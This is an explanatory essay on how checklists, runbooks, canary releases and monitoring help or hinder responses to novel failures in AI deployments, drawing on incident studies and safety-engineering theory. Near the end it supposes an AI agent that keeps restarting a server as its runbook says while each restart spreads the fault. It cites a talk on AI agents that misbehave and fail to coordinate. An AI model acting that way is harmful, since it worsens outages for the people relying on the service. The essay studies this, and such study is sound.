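# Standardised Procedures and Novel Failures in AI Deployment

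## Checklists, runbooks, monitoring and the failures they do not foresee

Organisations that deploy AI systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants and hospital tools, rely largely on standardised procedures to run them. A checklist is a short list of items to confirm before or during a task, such as launching a new model. Software firms cite the checklists used by pilots and surgical teams as precedents. A runbook gives written steps for diagnosing and fixing a particular kind of incident; companies also call it a playbook, a troubleshooting guide or a standard operating procedure (SOP). Routine monitoring continuously measures chosen signals and sends an alert when one crosses a preset threshold.

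Checklists, runbooks and monitoring all depend on someone having thought of a failure in advance. A failure is anticipated if a check, an alert or a runbook for it existed before it happened, and novel if none did. Few engineers doubt that procedures help with anticipated failures, though how much they help is debatable. It is harder to say whether procedures improve, worsen or have no effect on how people handle novel failures.

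### One model update, from checklist to rollback

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a customer-support assistant on a large language model, a program that generates text, and wants to replace the model with a newly trained version.

The work begins with a launch checklist. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large online services running), gives typical entries. One pairs the question of whether users could abuse the service with an instruction to limit how many requests each user may send. For a model update, the checklist would also include evaluations, which are standard tests of a model's behaviour or ability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that test evidence holds only for the exact configuration tested, so after any change of prompt,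 model, tool or workflow, engineers must retest whatever the change affects.

Google wants every question on its launch checklist to be justified, "ideally by a previous launch disaster". This rule keeps the list short (at one time a new question needed a vice president's approval), but it also makes the list largely a record of what has already gone wrong. Google's launch engineers know this. Before Android launched, the company had little experience of consumer devices whose software it could not repair within hours or days, so the engineers worked with mobile specialists to drop the questions that did not apply and write new ones from first principles. This worked because somebody recognised in advance that the launch was unusual.

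After completing the checklist, the engineers make a canary release before switching every user over. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation of how the change performs. In Google's worked example, the new version is faulty and fails 20% of its requests, but it receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail instead of the 20% that would fail in a full release. Because the canary receives so little traffic, the fault is hard to see in the overall error rate, so engineers compare the canary directly with the old version. If the two differ too much, the release software can restore the old version automatically.

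A canary's usefulness depends on the measurements that engineers choose for it. Google suggests perhaps a dozen at most, because each needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour and engineers soon ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms. A canary that runs at a quiet hour will also miss defects that appear only under heavy load. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, describe a similar staged rollout for AI applications, with a threshold to meet before each stage. They treat the thresholds as provisional because the value of an application becomes clear only in real use.

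Suppose the update passes its canary and goes to all users, and requests begin to fail the next morning. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 and reproduces one of the company's alerts for this situation. It fires when more than 4% of a service's calls fail over 60 minutes. Google's faulty canary, with an overall failure rate of 1%, would not have triggered it. The alert includes a link to the runbook and a count of error messages. In the paper's example, one of the messages reports expired secret keys, which immediately identifies the cause.

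The alert goes to the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond to incidents. Google's *On-Call* explains that a new alert usually gets its own runbook entry, which gives the severity of the problem, debugging suggestions and possible fixes. Google credits these entries with less stress, fewer human errors and a shorter mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average time from the start or report of an incident to its resolution. This is a judgement from long experience, unsupported here by a controlled comparison.

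In the invented case, the engineer doesn't recognise any of the error messages. She performs a rollback, returning the service to the previous version of the model, and the errors stop. The team works out what went wrong only afterwards, and writes a postmortem, an account of the incident, its causes and the changes made after it. One of those changes may well be a new question on the launch checklist, so that the team anticipates the failure next time.

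### Novel in cause, in symptom or in the response it needs

Nobody had previously seen the defect that caused that failure, but the symptom, a rising error rate, was familiar. An alert covered it, and a standard remedy fixed it.

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) describes actions that reduce the harm from many different outages and that an engineer can take without fully understanding the current one. The most common is rollback, which means undoing the latest change. Others are moving traffic to a healthy site, adding capacity and blocking a single abusive user. Rollback often helps whatever the defect was because, in Google's experience, most incidents follow a change to software or configuration. Nuclear plant operators similarly use symptom-based procedures, which they choose by what they observe without first diagnosing the cause.

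Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe generative-AI incidents at Microsoft that Chen and colleagues classified, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code, and 15.2% by rollback. Engineers still need some diagnosis to choose the right response. Mace gives the case of a team that moves traffic away from a failing site when the cause is a new release. Half an hour later, the next site receives the release and fails in the same way. Mace adds that far too many teams believe they have a safe rollback and discover during an outage that they do not.

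A new symptom is a worse problem because monitoring may miss it, and nobody opens a runbook or rolls anything back until they notice a failure. AI systems are prone to such failures. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* warns of requests that return a success code with the wrong content, and a language model can keep doing this in fluent prose. Invalid output of this sort made up 14.5% of the severe incidents in the Microsoft study. The cause can be as ordinary as a worn-out graphics processor, the chip on which the model runs, which can turn the model's answers into gibberish while every request appears to succeed.

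Chen and colleagues found that customers or engineers reported 38.3% of generative-AI incidents before any monitor raised an alert, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. New symptoms may not account for the whole gap. Almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other services, and the data end in early 2024. In many of these cases, a suitable monitor may have been possible but not in place.

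In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) distinguishes failures that the available signals would have revealed if someone had installed the monitor from failures that no analysis of those signals could have detected. More monitoring fixes the first problem, but the second requires a different kind of evidence, such as people reading the outputs. Bajaj also describes a case from another researcher's work in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5. OpenAI and Anthropic both learned in 2025, from incidents with GPT-4o and Claude, that measurements can look healthy while quality declines.

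Bajaj classes 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This figure is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. One independent researcher assembled the sample from court documents, regulatory filings and published postmortems, which are likely to over-represent silent failures that did lasting harm, and one of the six classes of failure counts as silent by definition.

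Finally, a failure may have a known cause and an obvious symptom but still require a response that nobody has prepared. If a supplier changes a model without notice, a company that rents it may see exactly what has happened, but it has no earlier version of its own to restore. Chen and colleagues describe a malicious user who got round a limit on the size of batch requests. The engineers blocked the user, switched on a validation check and imposed a maximum, a combination they devised on the spot.

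Improvised fixes of this kind ended 22.4% of the severe AI incidents. In other cloud services, they ended 54.7% of incidents, and did so faster than any category of fix did for generative AI. Engineers evidently improvise on easy problems as well as strange ones, so the 22.4% is probably not the share of failures that runbooks did not cover.

These distinctions also help reconcile two of Google's rules on monitoring. Google says a page, an alert that interrupts someone immediately, should concern a problem nobody has seen before, since software should handle familiar ones. It also tells engineers never to raise an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits. The rules are compatible if only the cause is new. Engineers can then set alerts for a few familiar symptoms that hurt users, whatever causes them. Neither rule helps with a failure that has a new symptom.

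### The weak claim and the strong claim

Criticism of procedures often conflates two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that procedures do not help with unforeseen failures. The strong claim is that they make people or organisations worse at handling such failures.

Practitioners readily accept something close to the weak claim. In *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, Rees thinks it infeasible to assume any playbook is complete, and warns that those that try to cover everything become hard to maintain and search. The weak claim is false as a universal statement, though, because a rehearsed rollback helps with many failures whose cause is new. It is most plausible when the symptom or the necessary response is new.

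Let N be the hours a team without procedures loses to a novel failure, and N′ the hours a team with procedures loses to the same failure. The weak claim implies that N′ equals N, and the strong claim implies that N′ is greater than N. If procedures help even here, perhaps because they free attention or supply a working rollback, N′ is smaller than N and both claims are false.

To tell these apart, a researcher has to present the same novel failure to comparable people with and without procedures, preferably assigned at random, and compare the results. Much of the evidence that looks relevant lacks this comparison. Suppose that engineers with runbooks take far longer over novel failures than over familiar ones. We would expect this under the weak claim, under the strong claim, or if procedures helped a little, because novel failures are harder for everybody. A postmortem in which an engineer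 spent an hour on the wrong runbook is more suggestive. It shows that a procedure misled someone once, but an engineer with no runbook might have spent three hours on wrong guesses.

The phrase "without procedures" is also ambiguous. It may describe an engineer who has used runbooks for years but has none for the current failure, or one who learned the job without them. Comparing engineers who have a runbook with the first group can test whether the document distracts its reader. Only a comparison with the second group can test whether years of following runbooks have weakened engineers' ability to diagnose failures, and that experiment is much harder to arrange.

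### When procedures pay

Even if the strong claim is true, an organisation may be right to keep its procedures, because the gains on anticipated failures can outweigh the losses on novel ones. Let K be the cost of an anticipated failure without procedures and K′ the lower cost with them. Let q be the share of failures that are novel. The average cost of a failure is then (1 − q)K + qN without procedures and (1 − q)K′ + qN′ with them. Procedures pay as long as the second sum is smaller than the first, which comes to:

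q < (K − K′) / ((K − K′) + (N′ − N))

Suppose, for illustration, that procedures shorten an anticipated failure from 10 hours to 4 but lengthen a novel one from 40 hours to 52. They save 6 hours on each anticipated failure and add 12 to each novel one, so they break even when 6/18, or one third, of failures are novel. If 10% of failures are novel, the average failure lasts 13 hours without procedures and 8.8 hours with them. If 50% are novel, the averages are 25 and 28 hours, and the organisation would do better without procedures.

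Under the weak claim, N′ − N is zero, and procedures save time overall at any novel share below 100%, ignoring the time spent writing and maintaining them. Under the strong claim, the result depends on the size of the loss. If a novel failure took an extra 594 hours instead of 12, the break-even share would drop to 1%. The argument is therefore stronger where a single mishandled surprise can be catastrophic than where it only slows a chatbot for an afternoon.

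Real values of q are hard to find. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) provides a rough substitute by scoring how relevant past cloud incidents are to new ones. For 10.7% of incidents, even the best match scored below 0.2, and the paper counts these as entirely unique. Another 18.8% had a highly relevant precedent, with a score above 0.8. The remaining 70% or so had a precedent of some relevance. The share of novel incidents is therefore 10.7% if only the unique ones count, but 81.2% if every incident without a highly relevant precedent does. The invented break-even point of one third lies between these figures, so the verdict on procedures could depend on which definition is used. Even where a precedent exists, the earlier team may not have written a usable runbook.

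The benefit of a runbook can come quickly. According to *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023), 93.8% of recurring cloud incidents came back within 20 days, and incidents in one category recurred 11 times in 15 days. A runbook written after the first occurrence would have justified the effort of writing it within about two weeks. But some incidents recurred because the first response had left the underlying cause in place, and fixing that cause would have helped more than any runbook.

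### How good procedures can make the averages look worse

Ordinary incident statistics can mislead anyone who uses them to test the strong claim, as another invented example shows. A company has 100 incidents a year, of which 90 are anticipated and take 1 hour each, and 10 are novel and take 10 hours each. The company introduces checklists and canary releases that prevent 80 of the 90 anticipated incidents but have no effect on the novel ones.

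| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated incidents (1 hour each) | 90 | 10 |
| Novel incidents (10 hours each) | 10 | 10 |
| Novel share of all incidents | 10% | 50% |
| Total hours | 190 | 110 |
| MTTR | 1.9 hours | 5.5 hours |

MTTR has almost tripled because there are fewer easy incidents to bring the average down, and half of all incidents are now novel. Every novel incident took exactly as long as before, and the company spent 80 fewer hours on incidents. A manager who saw only the MTTR and the share of novel incidents might wrongly conclude that the staff had become less capable.

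The same mistake can make the break-even formula give the wrong answer. In the formula, q is the novel share of the failures that would occur without procedures, here 10%. If the manager instead uses the 50% observed afterwards, with the one-third threshold from the earlier example, the procedures appear to do more harm than good because the calculation leaves out the 80 incidents they prevented.

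Selection can also make procedures look more effective than they are. Chen and colleagues report that incidents with a troubleshooting guide ended sooner than incidents without one, and they attribute the difference to the guides. The guides probably helped, as the case of the expired keys suggests. But teams write guides for problems they already know, and known problems would tend to be quicker to solve even without a guide. Comparing incidents of the same type before and after the guide was written would provide better evidence.

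Chen and colleagues also found that generative-AI incidents took longer to mitigate than others, 1.12 against 0.65 in normalised units of time. They broke the averages down to check whether a different mix of incidents could explain the gap, but it persisted within every type of fix, at every level of severity, and both with and without a guide. The equivalent step for the strong claim is to track novel failures separately. In the invented company that would mean tracking ten incidents a year, which is very few for detecting a change in how well people handle them. Calculating a rate would also require a measure of exposure, such as hours of work or calls to tools, which Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports seldom record.

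## Safety engineering theories of procedures and surprise

A company with ten novel failures a year can learn little from its own statistics about whether procedures hinder its staff. Safety engineers instead ask what happens to people and organisations when a procedure no longer fits the situation. They developed their theories from accidents and near misses in power stations, aircraft and chemical plants. Most accept something like the weak claim but disagree about the strong one. Several who seem to blame procedures actually blame the way managers enforce them.

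### Rules to follow or resources for action

*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) contrasts two models of how procedures produce safety. In the rule-following model, a procedure is the best thought-out, and therefore safest, way to do a job. Operators recognise a situation and apply the matching rule, and accidents happen when they fail to do so. Managers who think this way respond to an accident by writing more rules or enforcing existing ones more strictly.

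Dekker prefers to treat a procedure as a resource for action, one of several aids that a skilled person draws on. No procedure can list every circumstance in which it applies, so someone has to judge whether, when and how to use it. His example is the checklist that airline crews run before landing. A computer could carry out most of the items, such as lowering the wheels. When he wrote, no airliner had fully automated the list, because approaches differ in timing and workload and the pilots have to fit the items to the approach.

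A study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents, which seems to support the rule-following model. Dekker objects that such studies look only at accidents. If crews depart from procedure just as often on flights that end safely, the departures don't explain the accidents.

Departures from procedure are common in work that goes well. For *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026) fitted cameras to the hard hats of 14 operators transferring chemicals at a petrochemical plant, and compared 1,422 steps with the written procedures. The operators altered 32.9% of the steps, most often by changing their order, and completed every task. But the researchers filmed normal operations, so they could not observe how the same people would handle a leak that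 no procedure covered.

Some pilots say they depart from procedure for the sake of safety. *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems* (Slater, Nomoto and Steen, 2025) describes another team's survey of 39 European airline pilots. In the previous year, 43% had deliberately departed from standard procedures occasionally or frequently, and 53% of those had met situations in which strict adherence would have reduced safety margins. This second group was only about nine pilots, and they were judging their own decisions.

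Someone who meets a surprise can therefore go wrong in two ways, which Dekker calls a double bind. Others will blame her for rigidity if she keeps to a procedure that no longer fits, and for disobedience if she departs from it without knowing enough and fails.

He illustrates the double bind with the loss of Swissair Flight 111 near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998. The crew smelled burning and soon reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and wanted to dump fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, put off the fuel decision and insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, the crew lost control, and all 229 people on board died.

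Dekker thinks the checklists became steadily less relevant to what was happening in the aircraft, but he doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved it. The crew did not know how serious the fire was, how long they had, or whether they could skip the fuel dumping and still land. His account of the two pilots also rests on a newspaper article. In its final report, published after the journal had accepted his paper, Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that, even counting from the first smell, the crew did not have enough time to land at Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible. The case illustrates the dilemma well, but it is poor evidence that following a checklist caused deaths.

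Dekker's main argument concerns pressure to comply. Threats of punishment, he says, make people demand more evidence before they depart from a procedure, and gathering evidence takes time that an emergency may not allow. A small calculation, which is not in his paper, makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability p that the procedure does not fit. If it doesn't and she follows it anyway, the loss is F. If it does fit and she abandons it, the loss is A. Assume that the right choice costs nothing. Her expected loss is then pF if she follows the procedure and (1 − p)A if she adapts, so she should adapt when:

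p > A / (A + F)

With F at 30 and A at 10, she should adapt once she is more than 25% sure that the procedure is wrong. If managers punish needless departures severely enough to add 20 to her own loss, A rises to 30 for her and her threshold rises to 50%. She will then follow a procedure she ought to abandon whenever she is between 25% and 50% sure it is wrong.

Managers apply this pressure because it also prevents some failed adaptations. If operators tend to overrate their own judgement, a higher threshold may reduce the total loss. Dekker accepts that giving people leeway without the skill to use it leads to more failed adaptations. He wants organisations to train people to recognise when a procedure doesn't fit, which would improve the operator's estimate of p without changing the threshold.

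Dekker accepts the weak claim, since he thinks guidance written in advance is inadequate for novel situations. He also makes a version of the strong claim, in which the harm comes from enforcing procedures rather than from the written procedures themselves. To test this version, a researcher could present the same novel failure to crews from strict and lenient organisations. Dekker would be wrong about it if the strict crews adapted as quickly and as well as the lenient ones. His paper describes cases but does not make this comparison.

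### Searching for a rule that nobody has written

People may cling to a procedure even when nobody threatens to punish them for abandoning it. Rasmussen (1983), in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, explains why by separating three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs without conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may be learned from experience or from written instructions. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule applies. The person must then state the goal, reason from a mental model of the system, and test possible plans in thought or by trial and error.

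People also read their instruments differently at each level. Someone following rules treats a reading as a sign that calls for a particular action, while someone reasoning about an unfamiliar fault has to treat it as information about the state of the system and use it to work out causes. Rasmussen argues that this shift is difficult and quotes two operators from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979.

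During the Three Mile Island accident, coolant was escaping through a stuck valve, but one gauge showed a high level. Frederick, an operator, told Congress that he thought there was too much coolant because he was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, which its writers had based on the accidents they expected. His colleague Faust described the crew trying to decide which of several procedures to use, but nobody had written one for what was happening.

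This is a plausible mechanism for the strong claim. The procedure suggested a wrong interpretation, and the search for a better procedure used up time. But there was no comparison crew without emergency procedures, and such a crew might have misread the gauge too. Rasmussen's account would be weakened if people with procedures noticed that something didn't fit, and began to reason about causes, as early as people without them.

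Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, come close to stating the weak claim. Operators handle familiar events through experience. For unfamiliar events that designers anticipated, they can use procedures or automatic controls. When nobody anticipated the event, they must improvise. The paper calls unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents, and mentions reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that procedures weakened anybody. Novel events may account for a large share of accidents, as they did in the invented company, because procedures prevented many of the others.

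Vicente and Rasmussen also think that some preparation helps with failures nobody has listed. Designers usually choose a set of possible events and then decide what information operators need to diagnose each one. A display based on the relationships that hold whenever a plant is working normally, such as the balance of mass and energy, can also reveal faults nobody predicted, because any fault breaks one of those relationships. The weak claim may therefore hold for written procedures but not for monitoring.

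### Losing practice

To reason about an unfamiliar fault, operators need a good mental model of the system. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asks how operators can develop one when machines do the ordinary work. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. When they take over, something is probably wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

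An operator who rarely controls a plant by hand is likely to be less skilled at it, because, as Bainbridge points out, manual skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but one who is out of practice may set it oscillating, and then struggle to tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from her own mistakes. Knowledge also fades if people rarely use it, and they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Someone who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over control to find this out. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

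According to Bainbridge, even a motivated person stops monitoring a display effectively after about 30 minutes if it hardly ever changes. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

Much of this concerns machines, so it applies most directly to tools such as automatic rollback, which handle familiar failures in place of on-call engineers. An engineer who follows a runbook still performs the steps and so keeps some of the practice. But Bainbridge extends her argument to instructions. She says that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who can work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent". She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then depend on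 their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation.

Bainbridge makes a long-term version of the strong claim, in which the harm comes from years of routine and not necessarily from the document in front of the operator. This version would be false if engineers who had relied on runbooks and automation for years diagnosed novel failures as well as engineers who had learned without them. She thinks the harm is avoidable and recommends regular hands-on control or, failing that, practice on a simulator with faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general strategies. In her view, failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, but in somewhat slower ones an operator may gain time through heavily rehearsed manual actions.

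### Planning and improvising at once

An organisation might also become worse at handling surprises, even if no one loses skill, by spending its resources on the wrong kind of protection. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He thought anticipation was sensible for well-understood dangers, but that when dangers are poorly understood, guarding against a long list of guesses uses up resources that could have helped with whatever actually happened.

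For an AI company, adding 50 questions to a launch checklist would be anticipation, while keeping spare servers and leaving engineers time to investigate would be resilience. A tested rollback is partly both.

Wildavsky's argument supports the strong claim only if procedures compete with general resources for the same budget. Procedures may instead free up resources. The invented company saved 80 hours a year by preventing routine incidents, and its engineers could have spent those hours preparing for surprises. If companies with extensive procedures generally had as much spare capacity as others and recovered equally well, the trade-off would not exist.

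In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that operators neither expect nor immediately understand, and tightly coupled if faults spread quickly and leave little room for delay. Tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses because there is no time to debate, while complex systems need operators to use their own discretion because people at the centre cannot foresee the interactions. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both approaches. Perrow thought no organisation could provide them together, and concluded that serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, though rare.

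Perrow's theory supports the weak claim for complex systems. It supports the strong claim only where central rules take away discretion that operators need, and it gives no reason to expect harm from central rules in a tightly coupled but simple system such as a dam. It would count against the theory if an organisation safely combined firm central control with real local discretion for years in complex, fast-moving work.

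Researchers who studied American aircraft carriers called them high-reliability organisations, meaning organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. In passages that Dekker quotes, Rochlin and colleagues (1987) reported that crews wrote down little of how they ran flight operations, that practices differed between ships, and that no book explained how to fit heavier new aircraft into existing routines, so crews had to learn this at sea. Other members of the research group described a hierarchy that was strict in quiet periods but loosened when the pace rose, so that decisions passed to whoever had the relevant experience, whatever their rank. Rochlin later attributed the safety of such organisations partly to a constant expectation of surprise.

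The carriers are a serious challenge to Perrow but offer little evidence about the strong claim. Their record suggests that an organisation can be safe with few written procedures, but it doesn't show that more procedures would have made the crews worse. Dekker cites them as an example of safe work with no procedures at all, which goes further than the remark that crews wrote little down. The researchers also chose organisations with good records, which is the opposite mistake to the one Dekker finds in accident studies. Their theory would be much weaker if organisations with the same habits often had bad accidents.

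Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, writes in *Safety-III* that organisations devoted to high-reliability principles have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the reports on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. She does not count the organisations that followed the same principles without an accident, so her evidence is a selection of cases. Her conceptual objection is stronger. She argues that reliability is different from safety, because a hospital can repeat a harmful treatment perfectly on every patient. A standardised procedure makes results more repeatable, whether they are good or bad.

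### Resilience engineering and Leveson's objections

Resilience engineering is a school of safety research that studies how people keep systems working when events go beyond the plan. David Woods, one of its founders, writes in a chapter of *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (2024), edited by Le Coze and Journé, that greater pressure to comply with plans and procedures "inevitably increases brittleness". A brittle system performs well within its limits but collapses quickly when events push it beyond them.

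Woods argues that pressure to comply leads staff to hide the workarounds that keep the work going, so managers see a plan that appears to succeed and never learn where it fails. After an accident, the managers blame disobedience and increase the pressure. The survey of European pilots fits part of this account. According to Slater and colleagues, pilots had formally reported only about a third of their safety-driven departures from procedure.

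Yet Woods thinks plans are necessary, even for dealing with surprises. An engineer can recognise an event as abnormal only if she knows what normally happens, which she can learn from a plan. A plan especially helps her notice when an expected event has not happened. If Woods is right, even the weak claim is overstated, because a procedure can help someone detect a failure that its writers did not imagine.

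He therefore sees no real conflict between central planning and local discretion. In his view, senior staff should set priorities and provide support, while the people closest to the problem revise the plan as events require. His model is Space Shuttle mission control, whose staff practised for many anomalies but still expected the next one to be unlike any they had practised.

Woods cites case studies and mathematical theory as evidence that compliance pressure does harm, but he overstates the case by saying it does so "inevitably". A single organisation that tightened enforcement and handled novel failures as well as before would refute that claim. His broader warning that every plan will eventually meet events it does not cover is almost impossible to refute, because he gives no timeframe.

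Erik Hollnagel, another leading figure in resilience engineering, contrasts Safety-I, the effort to reduce the number of things that go wrong, with Safety-II, which aims to increase the number that go right. He regards variation in how people work as inevitable and useful. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper that returns to Bainbridge, similarly calls variability an indispensable asset. This implies that any procedure strict enough to suppress variation removes something people need when conditions change. That strong claim would be wrong if closely standardised teams coped with novel failures as well as teams with more freedom.

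Leveson rejects Hollnagel's contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. She says nobody actually practises Safety-I, since hospitals work to control infection before an outbreak occurs, and engineers keep people in automated systems because people are flexible. She also argues that getting more things right does not mean fewer things go wrong, since a chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while releasing more and more toxic waste.

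She is especially doubtful about learning from success. When people skip a step and nothing happens, they conclude the step was unnecessary, but the conditions in which it matters may not have arisen yet. Sociologists call a related process normalisation of deviance. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a change in how they worked combined to give a patient a massive overdose. The same objection applies to the petrochemical study, because completing every task did not prove the altered steps were safe.

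Leveson also defends emergency procedures, because pilots cannot understand every part of an aircraft's design and a crew with 20 seconds left has no time to reason from first principles. She accepts that procedures can fail and wants pilots to be trained to try something else when one does, but she sees no reason to think that having procedures makes pilots less capable. An experiment in which pilots improvised better without emergency procedures would be evidence against her view, especially if they had little time.

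In her view, people's ability to adapt depends on the design of the system. They need to know that something is wrong, have accurate and timely information about the system's current state, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement. Trained operators tried to respond, but without power they lacked the instruments and equipment they needed.

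Some failures that look like rigid rule-following may happen because people lack the information or the means to respond. An on-call engineer who can see error rates but not the model's answers, and who has no earlier version to restore, may do badly in a novel failure with or without a runbook. A fair test of the strong claim would have to give both groups the same information and the same means of acting on it.

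One of Leveson's cases supports Hollnagel more than she allows. A hospital nurse had never given a certain drug before similar operations, and no harm had followed. A new surgical technique then made the drug necessary. Nobody told the nurse, the handover between doctor and nurse included no question about the drug, and everyone assumed that someone else had given it. Investigators studied the problem after it happened a third time. They could explain it only by finding out how the handover usually worked, which is close to what Hollnagel recommends. The staff had followed their usual practice, which became dangerous because the operation had changed.

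### Literal-minded machines

Woods has since applied his ideas to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. In his 2025 talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, he returns to a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation its model represents but cannot tell whether it is actually in that situation. An agent following a runbook could fail this way if it kept restarting a server as instructed while each restart spread the fault. This would be the failure to adapt that Dekker describes, though fear of punishment would not explain it.

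The talk also summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic safeguards sometimes made the crew's task harder, because a failure they missed could take longer to diagnose and a false alert could prompt the wrong action. In other cases, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft was harder to recover, much as Bainbridge had feared. Crews played a central part in resolving these problems by changing which automated systems were in control.

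Because the researchers examined only incidents and accidents, they could not weigh these harms against the failures the same safeguards prevented. Their findings concern aircraft automation, and the talk reports no trial of AI agents with written procedures, so the strong claim is still a hypothesis for such agents. The claim would be wrong if agents with a runbook that didn't fit the situation noticed this and changed course as often as agents told only the goal.

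## Sociological accounts of routine work

People, like machines, sometimes keep applying a rule to a situation it doesn't fit. Safety engineers explain this mainly by the operator's task and the system's design, while sociologists look at what the organisation rewards, what it accepts as evidence and what the operator's colleagues have come to regard as normal. The best-known sociological accounts all predate the deployment of large language models, so any conclusions drawn from them about a launch review or an AI incident are inferences.

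### Rules that replace their purpose

Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) uses Thorstein Veblen's phrase "trained incapacity" to describe abilities that become blind spots when conditions change. Merton illustrates this with chickens that learn to come for food at the sound of a bell. The farmer can later use the same bell to call them to slaughter. A chicken that had never learned the signal would stay away, so the trained chickens are worse off than untrained ones.

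Merton's other idea, goal displacement, is more about what people want than what they notice. An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains them to respect the rules and rewards them with secure careers. In time they value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose. They then apply a rule even to cases its writers never imagined. Merton gives the example of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused him citizenship because Byrd's expedition, though American, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

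The same displacement can happen in a launch review. Reviewers use a model's evaluation results as a proxy for whether it will serve its users safely, which is harder to determine. If managers judge a team by how many evaluations its model passes, the team will work on passing them. A reviewer who notices something odd that the checklist doesn't cover has nowhere to record it, and a colleague can truthfully reply that the checklist is complete.

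Merton gave examples but did not measure how often officials behave like this. An office without the residence rule might have treated Balchen better but other applicants more arbitrarily. Displacement is also not inevitable, since Google's launch engineers dropped the questions that didn't suit Android and wrote new ones. Merton adds a motive other than fear to Dekker's double bind, because staff who believe in a rule will follow it without any threat.

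### Challenger and the moving standard

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings sealing it failed in the cold. News reports on the presidential commission's findings focused on managers who had broken the rules.

The commission had treated NASA's waivers, for example, as reckless disregard for safety requirements. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same thing in NASA's records. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces remarks in which she describes discovering that the supposed violations followed NASA's own rules. Stricter compliance might have saved the crew if the commission was right, but it would have changed little if Vaughan was.

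In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which NASA came to accept growing risks in the shuttle programme. The process repeated in a cycle: a flight or test produced a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each time, the engineers compared the new damage with the standard they had accepted in the previous round. A cautious standard in 1977 had therefore become a very risky one by 1986, though nobody had made a large concession or noticed how far the standard had moved. The shuttle's repeated returns also seemed to confirm that the repairs worked. In Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, Vaughan said that people at NASA came to believe it would be safe to fly if they followed all the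 rules.

A company could repeat this pattern by comparing each new model only with its predecessor, as a canary release does. Suppose it accepts any version that scores no more than half a percentage point below the current one on a safety evaluation. If every release fell by the full half point, the score would drop from 95% to 85% after 20 releases, and every release would have passed. Comparing each version with the first as well would expose the decline.

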